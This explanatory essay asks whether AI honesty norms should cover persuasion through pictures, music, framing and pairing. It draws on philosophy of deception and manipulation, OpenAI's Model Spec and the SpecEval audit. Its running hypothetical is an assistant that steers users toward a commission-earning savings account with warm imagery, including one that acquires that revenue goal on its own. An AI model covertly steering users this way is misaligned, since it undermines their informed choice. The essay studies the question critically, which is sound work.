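# Should AI honesty norms cover persuasion that asserts nothing?

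## What is persuasion that asserts nothing?

Persuasion that asserts nothing works through images, sound, framing or pairing rather than through statements that can be true or false. The more technical term is non-propositional persuasion. Familiar examples come from advertising. A car drives along an empty coast road while a piano plays, and viewers may end up liking the car more without being told any facts about it.

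Persuasion that asserts nothing matters for AI because most honesty norms concern statements. An honesty norm is a rule or standard, which a developer, scholar or lawmaker may write, on what an AI system may lead people to believe. Most say that the system should not state what it believes to be false. A system could follow such a norm and still push its users towards one choice by what it shows or plays to them. Whether honesty norms should cover that kind of influence depends on distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

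### From assertion to manipulation

To assert something is to put it forward as true, so that others can hold the speaker to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes one family of theories that explains assertion by the responsibilities it creates. Someone who asserts that a bank account has no fees can be blamed if it does, and must defend or withdraw the claim when a listener asks "How do you know that?"

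People also get things across without asserting them. If A asks where John spends the summer and B answers "Somewhere in Canada", A will gather that B doesn't know the exact place, though B never said so. This is an implied claim, something the speaker intends the audience to take as true but doesn't state. The line between implying and asserting is blurry. A rhetorical question, for example, is grammatically a question but has the force of a statement.

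According to the most widely accepted definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. Philosophers dispute most of this definition. For example, some hold that a student who denies cheating to a dean who plainly knows better is lying, even though the student has no hope of convincing the dean. But philosophers mostly agree that lying requires a statement. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement. A few writers count silence as lying, but this makes lying and deceiving the same thing.

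A misleading truth, which philosophers call a palter, is a true statement that a speaker uses to suggest something false. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she had a date with him the night before.

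Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, which people can do without stating anything. They can wear a police uniform, for example, or pack a bag so that a thief thinks the house will be empty. Someone who only comes to like a product more has not been deceived, whatever caused the change, because they have not acquired a false belief. Some philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the belief by supplying evidence. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing in English vampires, Andrew has done something terrible, but on this view he has not deceived Ben. Similarly, if a tune made people believe that a bank was safe without giving them anything they took as a sign of safety, this stricter definition would not count it as deception.

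Rational persuasion means honestly giving reasons, and coercion means getting one's way by force or threats. Manipulation lies somewhere between them, and philosophers dispute its exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among the tactics commonly called manipulative. But not everything between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the panel almost no evidence about how he normally looks, yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation.

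Manipulation can also happen without deception. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives the example of Satan tempting Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. In the story, both things are true and Christ already knows them.

### Two savings accounts

A user asks an AI assistant to compare two savings accounts. The assistant describes the interest, fees and withdrawal terms truthfully and even-handedly, giving each account equal space. But it presents account A with a picture of a sunlit family and soft music, and account B with a picture of a wet grey street. The company that operates the assistant earns a commission on account A.

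The assistant hasn't lied, because every statement it made is true. Its statements aren't misleading either, since on their own they favor neither account. Deception is harder to rule out. If someone chose the pictures to make the user believe, wrongly, that A is the safer account, and the user comes to believe it, that person has deceived the user. But the user may form no new belief and simply feel warmer towards A. This case is difficult for an honesty norm because it involves no false belief. The user hasn't been coerced, because they can still pick B. The picture isn't a reason to pick A either, because sunshine in a photograph has no bearing on an interest rate. It falls in the disputed middle ground, along with the guilt trip and the interview suit.

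Whether the user knows about the commission is a separate matter, since the words and pictures in the comparison would be the same either way. It also matters that the assistant is speaking in its own voice. If the bank had asked it for a poster of the same family with the same music, the poster would be commissioned content, and most people expect a poster to be one-sided.

The operator might reply that every comparison has to be presented somehow. Defenders of "nudges", small design choices that steer people without forcing them, make the same point about cafeterias, where the manager must put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't permit anyone to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, the fact that every layout has some effect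 does not by itself excuse choosing a layout for its effect. The example doesn't show that the choice is wrong, though, because the shove does obvious harm and the harm of a sunny photograph is much less clear.

### What each means can change

Noggle describes a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Emotion also directs attention. In one of Noggle's cases, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up the layoffs that Jill fears at work. He wants the anxiety to distract her so that he can bully her into agreeing, and he doesn't need to say anything false to do it.

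For pictures and music, a slightly different list is useful: belief, liking, mood and attention. Liking is milder than desire, since a person can like account A without wanting to open it. The four means sort roughly as follows.

| Means | Changes most directly | Can also change |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Liking and mood | Attention, by drawing the eye; belief, if viewers take the picture to show a fact about the product |
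| Music | Mood | Liking, if the mood colours the product; belief, if listeners recognise a voice or tune and draw a conclusion |
| Framing | Attention | Liking, if the wording sounds attractive; belief, if the stressed fact suggests another that is false |
| Pairing | Liking | Mood, from whatever stands beside the product; belief, if standing together suggests a real connection |

The rows overlap because imagery and music are materials, while framing and pairing are ways of arranging them. For example, the sunlit family is an image, and the assistant pairs it with account A. Framing differs from the others because it usually needs statements. "Ninety per cent of patients survive" is an assertion, but choosing that sentence over "Ten per cent of patients die" asserts nothing.

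There is decent evidence for treating liking as separate from belief. Mitchell and Olson tested a theory that attitudes change only through beliefs. They showed people simple advertisements that contained either a verbal claim or visual information. People's beliefs about the product helped explain their attitude to the brand, but so did their attitude to the advertisement itself. Pham, Geuens and DePelsmaker (2013), in *The Influence of Ad-Evoked Feelings on Brand Evaluations*, looked for a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 1,576 consumers and 1,070 television commercials from more than 150 product categories. The feelings a commercial evoked substantially affected how people rated the brand. Because the commercials combined words, pictures and sound, the study doesn't show how much effect a tune has alone. Researchers study pairing separately as evaluative conditioning, which is a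 change in how much people like something because it has appeared together with something pleasant or unpleasant.

### Which pictures, sounds and frames carry a claim

Some images convey a claim almost as plainly as a sentence would. The *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describe an advertisement that shows a laser printer in a bird's nest on a branch, surrounded by dense forest. The text, in green type, reads "Buy our printer. Make a change." and doesn't mention the environment. The FTC still considers the advertisement deceptive, because the images and text together likely convey far-reaching environmental benefits that the seller almost certainly can't substantiate.

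A photograph on a loan offer can persuade without asserting anything. In *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues worked with a South African lender that mailed offers to 53,194 former clients, randomly varying the interest rate and the look of the letter. About 8.5% of clients applied. Using a photograph of a woman instead of a man raised the application rate by just over half a percentage point, about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by a quarter. The effect was statistically significant only among male clients.

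The researchers considered whether the photograph might have promised clients a pleasant meeting with an attractive loan officer. They found this implausible because most of the clients had visited a branch within the past year and knew the staff. If they are right, the photograph influenced a real financial decision without claiming anything. The result calls for some caution, since the researchers tested thirteen content variables and expected one to look significant by chance, although three did. Still, this is the closest real parallel to the savings example, and it fits what psychologists call the peripheral route to persuasion. *Central and Peripheral Routes* describes such approaches as emphasising cues with no bearing on the issue, such as pleasant pictures and attractive endorsers.

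Sound can also convey a false claim that nobody states, though not all sound does. In *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992), a US appeals court considered a radio commercial for corn chips whose makers had hired a singer to imitate Waits's gravelly voice. Waits publicly refused to do commercials. The words of the jingle praised the chips, and nobody in the commercial said that Waits was singing or had endorsed them. Witnesses testified that they had believed both, and the court upheld the jury's finding of false endorsement. The soft music under account A, by contrast, imitates nobody, and a listener would struggle to say what it was claiming.

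Framing persuades through the choice of wording. A rug maker that raises the recycled fibre in its rugs from 2% to 3% can truthfully label them "50% more recycled content than before". The FTC considers this likely to give a false impression that the increase is significant, so the label implies something false even though its words are true. A surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate seems to imply nothing extra, because each figure follows from the other. Yet some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate.

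Pairing a product with an image can make a claim as explicit as a certificate, though a picture of a family in the sun does not. In another FTC example, a product label shows a certifier's globe icon without any words. The product meets the certifier's standard for low chemical emissions, but in the FTC's view the icon alone still suggests far-reaching environmental benefits and a certification that covers all of them.

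A rough test of whether a message makes a claim, stated or implied, is whether someone could sensibly reply "That's not true!" One could answer the bird's nest with "That's not true, your printer is no greener than the others", but there is no such reply to a soft chord. The test is less clear for cases in between. Noggle describes a car advertiser who tells no outright lies but tries to create the impression that owning the car will make the buyer the epitome of youth, vigour and sex appeal. One could deny this, but the advertiser would say that nobody was supposed to take it literally. The sunlit family is probably closer to the loan letter than to the printer, though a user who took it to mean that A is the safer choice for families would be reading it as a claim.

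### Why AI raises the question

None of these techniques is new, but an AI system can produce a picture, a voice and a piece of music for each user and learn which ones work. This learning matters because it is hard to predict what will work. Bertrand and colleagues took most of their features from earlier psychological research and had only modest success in predicting which would matter. Photographs that matched the client's race had no significant effect, and neither did describing the lender's price advantage as a loss instead of a gain. They concluded that finding out what works in a particular market takes systematic field experiments, which for the lender meant sending tens of thousands of letters. An assistant that can see which account each user opens could run similar experiments during ordinary business and fit the results to the individual.

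The usual definition of deception requires an intention, but a system that adjusts its pictures to raise commissions could also produce the page with the sunlit family without anyone having planned its effect.

There are four possible answers. The first is that present norms, read fairly, may already cover the savings example. If they don't, the second is to widen the definition of honesty so that an honest system must also avoid influencing people with pictures and sounds that give them no reason for the choice. The third is to leave the definition alone and write a separate rule, either against manipulation or in favour of disclosing things like the commission. The fourth is that the example falls outside present norms and should stay there, because this kind of influence is too ordinary or too weak to need a rule.

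## What do AI honesty norms cover now?

Much of today's discussion of AI honesty goes back to *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. They worried about systems that can choose whichever sensible-sounding statement best serves some goal. A system that sells products might pick the statement most likely to lead to a sale, and a single system could tell personalised lies to millions of people without intending to deceive. They therefore define an AI lie as a false statement that a system selects because it benefits the speaker, while giving little or no weight to whether it is true.

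### Why the early proposals concern statements

Evans and colleagues distinguish a truthful system, which says only what is true, from an honest one, which says only what it believes. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that account A has no monthly fee because the assistant's data are a year out of date. If it tells a user that the account has no fee, it is being honest but not truthful.

"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) prefers truthfulness to honesty as the target, partly because nobody then has to settle what it means for an AI system to believe something. A standard that required only honesty would also give a system rewarded for saying something false an incentive to believe it. Since no system can be right about everything, the paper proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be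 false.

They also considered a rule against harmful falsehoods. To enforce it, an inspector would have to trace events well beyond the statement, which is difficult and expensive, and would still miss people who never realised they had been deceived. Checking a statement is simpler. The inspector can compare the fee the assistant quoted with the bank's price list, without knowing anything about the user.

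This explains why statements make a good first target, but it doesn't show that other kinds of influence are harmless. Evans and colleagues warn that training a system to win clicks on headlines or ads could produce falsehoods optimised for clicks, perhaps without the developers knowing. The same training could also produce photographs optimised for clicks, and checking the text against the facts wouldn't detect them. The comparison of savings accounts would pass that check, because every figure in it is correct and the sunny photograph contains no figure to check.

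People who audit AI systems still have good reason to prefer what they can check. *ASSERT* (2026) provides a rubric for judging deception in conversations. A system counts as deceptive if it conveys a commitment that conflicts with the documents and facts supplied to the auditor, or that goes beyond what they support. The rubric ignores intention, because a transcript doesn't reveal it. It covers more than falsehood, since a system can also fail by presenting a guess as settled. But a picture of a family in the sun doesn't commit the system to anything an auditor could check.

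### OpenAI's rules on lying and steering

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers more than false statements. The details below come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and being clear about what a model can do. The notes list no change to the rules on lying, steering or political manipulation, though both updates also included small edits.

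The strength of a rule depends on who can override it. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. A user-level rule is a default that the user or the operator can override with an explicit instruction. (The operator is the company that builds a product on the model; OpenAI calls it the developer.) Guidelines are weaker because context alone can override them.

OpenAI's rule "Do not lie" is a user-level default. It forbids intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. OpenAI adds that the assistant should avoid "deceptive behavior", which could include choosing a picture to create a false belief. But an operator can switch the default off. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a bot to deflect when users ask whether it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of the answer "I'm not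 sure". Operators who use a model to mislead people may still break OpenAI's separate usage policies.

Another part of the same rule is closer to the savings example. Unless someone has explicitly told it to, the assistant must not "covertly pursue goals" in a way that materially influences its content without disclosure and consent. OpenAI defines a message's content to include images and audio as well as text. So an assistant that had somehow acquired the goal of raising commissions, and chose sunny photographs to serve it, would seem to break this rule even if the user's beliefs stayed accurate. However, the consent can come from the operator rather than the user.

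The broadest relevant passage, OpenAI's "Don't have an agenda", forbids the assistant to steer the user, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation and selective emphasis, neither of which requires a false statement. An earlier default, listed in *Introducing the Model Spec*, was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would rule out a good argument as well as a manipulative picture. The later *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as avoiding steering users with an agenda, so that they can make their own best decisions.

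The phrase "of its own" limits this passage a good deal, because it leaves out any agenda the operator has. In another example, an operator tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI expects the assistant to comply, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same reasoning, an operator could tell the assistant to show account A in the sun. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, its own consumer product, where other companies' customisations must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, but doesn't define manipulation there.

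One of OpenAI's root rules, "No other objectives," allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It specifically bars the assistant from seeking revenue for OpenAI or other language model providers. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, for example, the assistant should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough.

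Suppose the savings assistant learned by trial and error to favour account A, though nobody told it to. It would be pursuing a goal of its own, which the root rule forbids. If the operator had instead ordered the sunny picture, the goal would come from an instruction, and the rules against the assistant's own goals would not apply. The user would see the same page and feel the same warmth in both cases. OpenAI's rules on steering therefore cover persuasion that asserts nothing, but they protect users more from the assistant's goals than from the operator's.

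### Politics, closeness and tone of voice

The rule on political manipulation is harder to override, because it is a root rule. OpenAI forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate" the political views of particular people or demographic groups. For example, the assistant may not write a campaign ad that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party. This holds even if nothing in the ad is false, so the rule covers persuasion through emotion. But it applies only to targeted content. OpenAI lets the assistant write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses everyone, and the same exception seems to cover a rousing campaign song for a general audience. OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit political campaigning.

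Another root rule bars the assistant from proactively escalating emotional closeness with users through flirtation or undue familiarity. If a user mentions feeling lonely, OpenAI wants a warm reply, but not one that includes "You are so special to me". That reply is a problem partly because it suggests feelings the assistant may not have. But the rule also restricts the closeness itself, whether or not the user believes anything false. So a developer can write a norm about what people come to feel without presenting it as a matter of honesty.

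The clauses that mention voice directly require the assistant to use the voice that the user or operator selected, though it can vary its tone and pace as a person would. It should use accents respectfully and change them only on request. OpenAI also wants spoken replies to be "contextually emotive", as if a human were speaking. These clauses don't distinguish a warm tone that suits the conversation from one that appears only when the assistant describes account A. An objection to the second would have to rest on the general rules about steering.

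OpenAI deals with framing more directly. When a question calls for an objective answer, the assistant should avoid subjective terms and give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. An assistant that discussed only the attractive features of account A would break this default even if every sentence were true. This is also a user-level rule, so an operator can change it.

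### The assistant's own voice and commissioned content

Most of these defaults concern answers the assistant gives in its own voice. OpenAI gives it much more freedom with commissioned content, such as a poster for a bank. The assistant should generally argue for any position when someone asks it to. It can write a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys, or try to change the mind of a user who says taxes are bad. It can also invent government statistics for a satirical article, because a user who asks for satire can't reasonably expect it to be true.

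One of OpenAI's examples of good work is an advertisement that pairs pastries with a mother's love. A user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI considers a plain announcement of the discount inadequate and prefers a reply with options such as "Nothing sweeter than a mother's love — except our pastries". The discount is a factual claim, but the line about mothers is meant to make the pastries more appealing. Few people would call the assistant dishonest for writing that line.

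OpenAI's root rules still apply to commissioned content, so a client can't order a political ad that exploits the fears of one demographic group. The default against lying also protects third parties, such as the people who will read the poster, but an explicit instruction can override it.

When an advertisement and the assistant's answer share a page, a user who sees only the finished page may not be able to tell which one a photograph belongs to. The photograph is advertising if the bank put it in a banner beside the answer, but it is part of what the assistant tells the user in its own voice if the assistant chose it to illustrate the answer.

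### Do models follow the published rules?

Other developers have also published standards. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against three documents. It divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, Anthropic's 2023 "constitution" into 49, and Google's rules for a system called Sparrow into 23. A language model generated test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Separate runs of a language model then judged whether the tested models' answers complied with the statements.

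The main score deliberately sets a low bar by measuring how often a developer's model satisfies the developer's own document, as judged by a model from the same developer. Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. On a separate average, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed 79% of the Model Spec, but Ahmed and colleagues report that it did worse on some important statements, including the one on political manipulation.

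That result matters here because the political rule is one of the few that firmly restrict emotional persuasion, but it is only modest evidence that the rule fails in practice. The researchers selected prompts to draw out a mixture of good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use. The judges also sometimes read the rules too literally. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency because OpenAI's text asked for generic advice, and Ahmed and colleagues blame that wording for the low scores.

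The audit is also somewhat out of date. OpenAI changed its rule on refusals in September 2025 and retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. SpecEval graded language models' answers to prompts, not their choice of pictures or music, so a model could get full marks and still show account A in sunshine.

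### Definitions of deception that need no assertion

Scholars differ on whether deception requires a claim. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines it narrowly as "successfully claiming false things to be true or vice versa", but acknowledges that this is a simplification. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. The survey bases its formal definition on studies of animals, which deceive each other without making statements. Neither definition applies when a user comes to like account A more but believes nothing false about it.

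*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical definition of deception that also doesn't require an assertion. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it doesn't believe itself. The definition uses causal models of games, in which a diagram shows which choices and facts affect which others.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the approach with a two-player game. One player knows whether it is strong or weak and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees only this move and then decides whether to attack. Since the player is rarely weak, its best plan is to defend every time, and the opponent's best plan is to attack only after a retreat. When a weak player defends, it misleads the opponent about its strength without making a statement.

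To test whether the player intends to prevent the attack, we imagine that the opponent was never going to attack. The player would then be content to defend when strong and retreat when weak. It has no other reason to bluff, so it must intend to prevent the attack. This test relies only on behaviour, which makes it useful for AI systems, since most people think such systems have no intentions, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out.

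The same test works for the savings page. If the assistant would leave out the sunny photograph if the user were certain to open account A anyway, then it intends to bring about the choice. But that isn't an intention to cause a false belief, so on an ordinary understanding of belief the assistant has not deceived anyone.

However, Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour as well. Roughly, someone believes a claim if they act as they would after seeing that it was true, and would have acted differently after seeing that it was false. A user who picks account A because it feels warm may act exactly like a user who has learned that A is safer. The definition could therefore count the first user as believing that A is safer, even though they would sincerely deny it. The savings example would then count as deception, but only by treating a liking as a belief.

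Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) defines deception and manipulation by their effect on the user, regardless of intention. AI content is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think). It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney writes about statements, but the definitions could also apply to pictures.

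The half about deception doesn't cover the savings example, because the user's beliefs about interest and fees may be the same as they would be under better conditions. The half about manipulation covers it only if the photograph led the user to choose account A when they would have chosen B after careful thought. The definition also doesn't cover a user who feels warmer towards A but still opens B. So Tarsney's test covers a change in liking only when it leads to a choice that the user wouldn't endorse. Applying the test would also bring back the difficulty that Evans and colleagues hoped to avoid, since an inspector would have to estimate what each user would otherwise have chosen.

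Some researchers use "deception" much more widely. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, apply it to subtle influence embedded in default settings, automated suggestions and conversation. The savings page would probably count. But they offer the idea as a starting point for discussion. A developer would need a more precise definition to use it as a rule, because almost every default influences somebody.

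The table applies the main norms and definitions to the four means of persuasion, giving each the widest reading that its wording reasonably allows.

| Norm or definition | Imagery | Music | Framing | Pairing | Covers liking without a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: truthful statements | No | No | Only whether each statement is true | No | No |
| OpenAI: "Do not lie" | If deceptive | If deceptive | If it hides something material | If deceptive | Only if the assistant covertly pursues a goal |
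| OpenAI: no agenda of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes, including selective emphasis | Yes | Yes, unless the agenda is the operator's |
| OpenAI: political manipulation | If targeted | If targeted | If targeted | If targeted | Yes, but only for political views |
| Ward and colleagues: deception | If it causes a false belief | If it causes a false belief | If it causes a false belief | If it causes a false belief | Not on the ordinary meaning of belief |
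| Tarsney: manipulation, extended beyond statements | If it distorts a choice | If it distorts a choice | If it distorts a choice | If it distorts a choice | Yes, if it distorts a choice |

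## Can a picture, a tune or a frame say something false?

The simplest way to bring the savings page under an honesty norm would be to find an implied claim in it. If showing account A with a sunlit family amounts to saying that A is safer, then the assistant has said something false and no new rule is needed. This approach works for some pictures and frames, but it is harder to apply to music.

### Pictures as answers

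Viebahn (2019) argues in *Lying with Pictures* that people can lie with a picture, although most definitions of lying seem to rule this out by requiring a statement. Suppose an insurer asks a driver what damage her car suffered in a crash, and she replies with only a photograph, edited to add a dent to the door. She has presented the dent as real, and the insurer can hold her responsible for that claim. On the view that ties assertion to responsibility, this is enough to count as asserting it. It would also be odd to call it a lie if she typed "The door is dented" but not if she sent the picture.

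People can also mislead with an accurate picture. If the dent is real but two years older than the crash, the photograph shows the door as it is. The driver misleads the insurer only by sending it in answer to that question.

The driver's photograph may be merely evidence, like a forged receipt, with any lie told on the claim form. That hardly matters for an honesty norm, because forging evidence to create a false belief is deception anyway. The insurer's question also determines which part of the photograph counts, which answers the objection that pictures show too much to assert anything in particular. The photograph includes a hedge and a grey sky, but she isn't vouching for either. If she showed the same picture in an exhibition of digital art, she wouldn't be vouching for the dent either.

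A picture's use therefore matters as much as its content. Suppose the savings page showed the front door of account A's bank with an official deposit-insurance sign on it, and someone had added the sign with editing software because the bank isn't insured. People comparing savings accounts want to know whether their money is safe, and the sign answers that question falsely. The sunlit family doesn't answer any question a user is likely to have about the account. Most viewers also know that families in bank photographs are models, so the picture doesn't mislead them about who these people are. (A caption reading "Our customers" would change that.)

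Philosophers of art separate what a picture depicts from the mood it expresses. A photograph edited to show a sign on a door that has none depicts something false. It's harder to see how a mood could be false. An advertisement for a bank account that shows a sunlit family persuades mostly through its mood, and the warm light doesn't depict the interest rate or anything else about the account. An honesty norm could fairly easily cover pictures, but it would rule out the edited photograph and still allow the advertisement.

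### Ninety per cent survive

Framing usually comes with a statement, which could be false, but two statements can frame the same fact differently and both be true. For example, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation reports the same result as one who says that 10% die.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being interchangeable. They call descriptions "information equivalent" only if listeners can't infer anything relevant to their decision from which one the speaker chose. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and half full if it used to be empty. A listener who knows this learns something about the glass's history from the wording, although both phrases describe the same amount of water.

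A surgeon's words could leak information in the same way, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose half of all operations are safer than the typical operation and half are riskier. Surgeons quote the survival rate for 80% of the safer ones but only 40% of the riskier ones. Out of 100 operations, they will quote it for 40 safer ones and 20 riskier ones. So a patient who hears a survival rate, and doesn't know what rate is normal, can conclude that the operation has a two-thirds chance of being one of the safer ones. If surgeons always quoted survival rates, the chance would stay at one half, and the patient would learn nothing from the choice of words.

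On this account, patients who respond to the frame may be reasoning sensibly. Fisher, a researcher at University College London, offers a different defence of them. Description invariance, a principle of rational choice theory, is roughly the rule that redescribing an option shouldn't change how a person ranks it. Fisher argues that anyone applying this principle to real people has to ask whether those people recognise that the two descriptions are equivalent. A patient who hasn't noticed that 90% survival means 10% mortality is missing information, which isn't the same as being irrational.

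If a frame can convey something to listeners, it can also convey something false. A surgeon who knows that an operation is riskier than most might quote its survival rate, hoping patients will assume it is safer than most. An honesty norm that covers implied claims already covers this kind of misleading truth. An AI assistant could mislead in the same way by reporting that 98% of customers with account A pay no fees and that 2% of customers with account B pay fees. The same share of customers pays fees on both accounts, but a user could reasonably infer that the assistant thinks fees are more of a problem with B.

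This inference only makes sense if users expect the assistant's wording to reflect its view of the accounts, as a person's might, and it isn't obvious that they do. Some patients may also feel better when they hear about survival, without inferring anything. The frame then changes how they feel about the operation without making a claim about it.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, thinks that framing can even cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. In one example, a shop posts a sign saying that it charges 3% extra for paying by credit card. The shop next door posts the same terms but calls the difference a discount for cash. The second shopkeeper correctly predicts that most people will wrongly think his shop is cheaper. Cohen calls this manipulation rather than deception, because both signs give accurate and equivalent information. He adds that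 if 95% of customers pay by card, the second sign is also the more natural way to describe the terms.

Information leakage makes this verdict less secure. The word "discount" suggests that the card price is the normal price, while "surcharge" suggests that the cash price is. If nearly everyone pays cash, a "discount" sign therefore suggests something false. Cohen counts a true sentence as communicating a falsehood if competent listeners would ordinarily take it to imply one, so by his standard some uses of framing could be deceptive.

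### Leaving facts out

Selective emphasis differs from choosing between equivalent descriptions because the listener can't work out the missing facts from what was said. For example, a listener can't work out account A's withdrawal penalty from its interest rate.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the example of Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob. Anna supports abortion rights and knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks they wouldn't justify his wariness, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she says is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion is justified. Breakey still thinks she manipulates Bob, because she controls what he knows in order to control what he concludes.

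Hiding a fact in the fine print counts as this kind of manipulation if the purpose is to suppress it, but putting the stronger points first or running out of time does not. What the listener has reason to expect also matters. Jurors know that the court keeps certain evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson will mostly mention the good points.

Breakey objects to Anna's conduct because it disrespects Bob's autonomy, not because she says anything false. But he also observes that people trying to persuade others usually present their case as complete. An honesty norm needs a claim to apply to, and this implied claim of completeness is one. An assistant that compares two accounts in its own voice, unlike a bank's poster, implies that it has covered what matters, so leaving out account A's penalty would make that implied claim false.

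However, choosing what to show people doesn't always imply a false claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nutrition labels might subtly lead people to choose food for its effect on their health instead of its taste, but nobody reads a label as claiming that taste doesn't matter.

### When some frame is unavoidable

The argument that an unavoidable influence must be innocent is strongest for framing. Doctors have to describe the outcomes of an operation in terms of survival or death, and even if they give both figures, they must give one first. Cohen makes a similar point about pills, which must have some colour. He argues that a manufacturer that tried to disclose the possible effects of the colour, size, brand name, packaging and wording would produce a comically long and confusing disclosure.

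This argument leaves out the difference between the shove in the crowded subway car and the bumping that was inevitable there. Similarly, two doctors might quote the same survival rate first, one because the hospital's form lists it first and the other because she earns a fee for each operation. Patients would have heard some figure first in either case, but only the second doctor chose hers to get them to agree to surgery.

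Although a doctor has to use some frame, she can avoid choosing it for its effect. She could give both figures and toss a coin to decide the order. The order might still influence each patient, but she wouldn't be using it to push them towards the operation. An assistant could also randomise which account it describes first. The argument that framing is unavoidable is much weaker when applied to pictures and music, because an assistant can compare savings accounts without a photograph or music.

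None of this makes framing dishonest. The shove on the subway is wrong because it deprives the rival of a fair chance at a job, but nobody would call it a lie. If choosing a frame for its effect is wrong, the reason may also have nothing to do with honesty.

### Music and the blue pill

Of the four means of persuasion, music is the hardest to read as a claim. A photograph depicts something and a frame comes with a sentence, but a soft chord has no picture or words. The exceptions are sounds with an established meaning. If an assistant tried and failed to transfer a user's money, then played the chime that the user's banking app reserves for completed payments, it would be telling the user something false. The piano under account A has no such meaning.

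To explain why a missing convention matters, Cohen discusses Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase in plain view so that others will believe he is leaving. People generally understand that packing a suitcase means going on a journey, so the man has in effect told them he is about to travel. Cohen counts this as deception even though the man says nothing.

Cohen contrasts it with a drug company that knows people associate calm more with blue than with orange, and so makes its tranquillisers blue. Customers come to believe that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which contain the same drug. The company intended this, but no convention makes blue mean "stronger than the competitor's pills". Cohen concludes that the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them. He says the same about a homeowner who makes a house smell of fresh pine so that buyers will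 overestimate its value.

Cohen's musical example is the jingle. Suppose an advertiser sets fully accurate and unbiased information to an upbeat tune. Through evaluative conditioning, listeners come to like the product, and liking it leads them to form unfounded beliefs about it. Psychologists disagree about how conditioning works, but Cohen needs only some cases to follow this pattern. He thinks the advertiser has manipulated listeners but "obviously" hasn't deceived them, because the information was accurate.

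This is a strong claim because it means that someone who chose the music on the savings page to give the user a false belief would not have deceived the user, even if the user came to hold that belief.

Cohen's reason is that a deceiver gives someone false information, which their judgement then handles normally, while a manipulator interferes with the judgement itself, for example by distracting someone or overloading them with detail. So for Cohen, deception requires that the deceiver communicate a falsehood and that the victim take that falsehood as the justification for their false belief.

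Oddly, the second condition counts as manipulation some cases that many people would call successful lies. Suppose a speaker tells a lie so implausible that the listener doesn't believe it at first. The listener then reasons that someone so cautious wouldn't risk saying such a thing unless it were true, and comes to believe it, as the speaker planned. Cohen classifies this as manipulation because the listener's belief rests on a misjudgement of the speaker's character.

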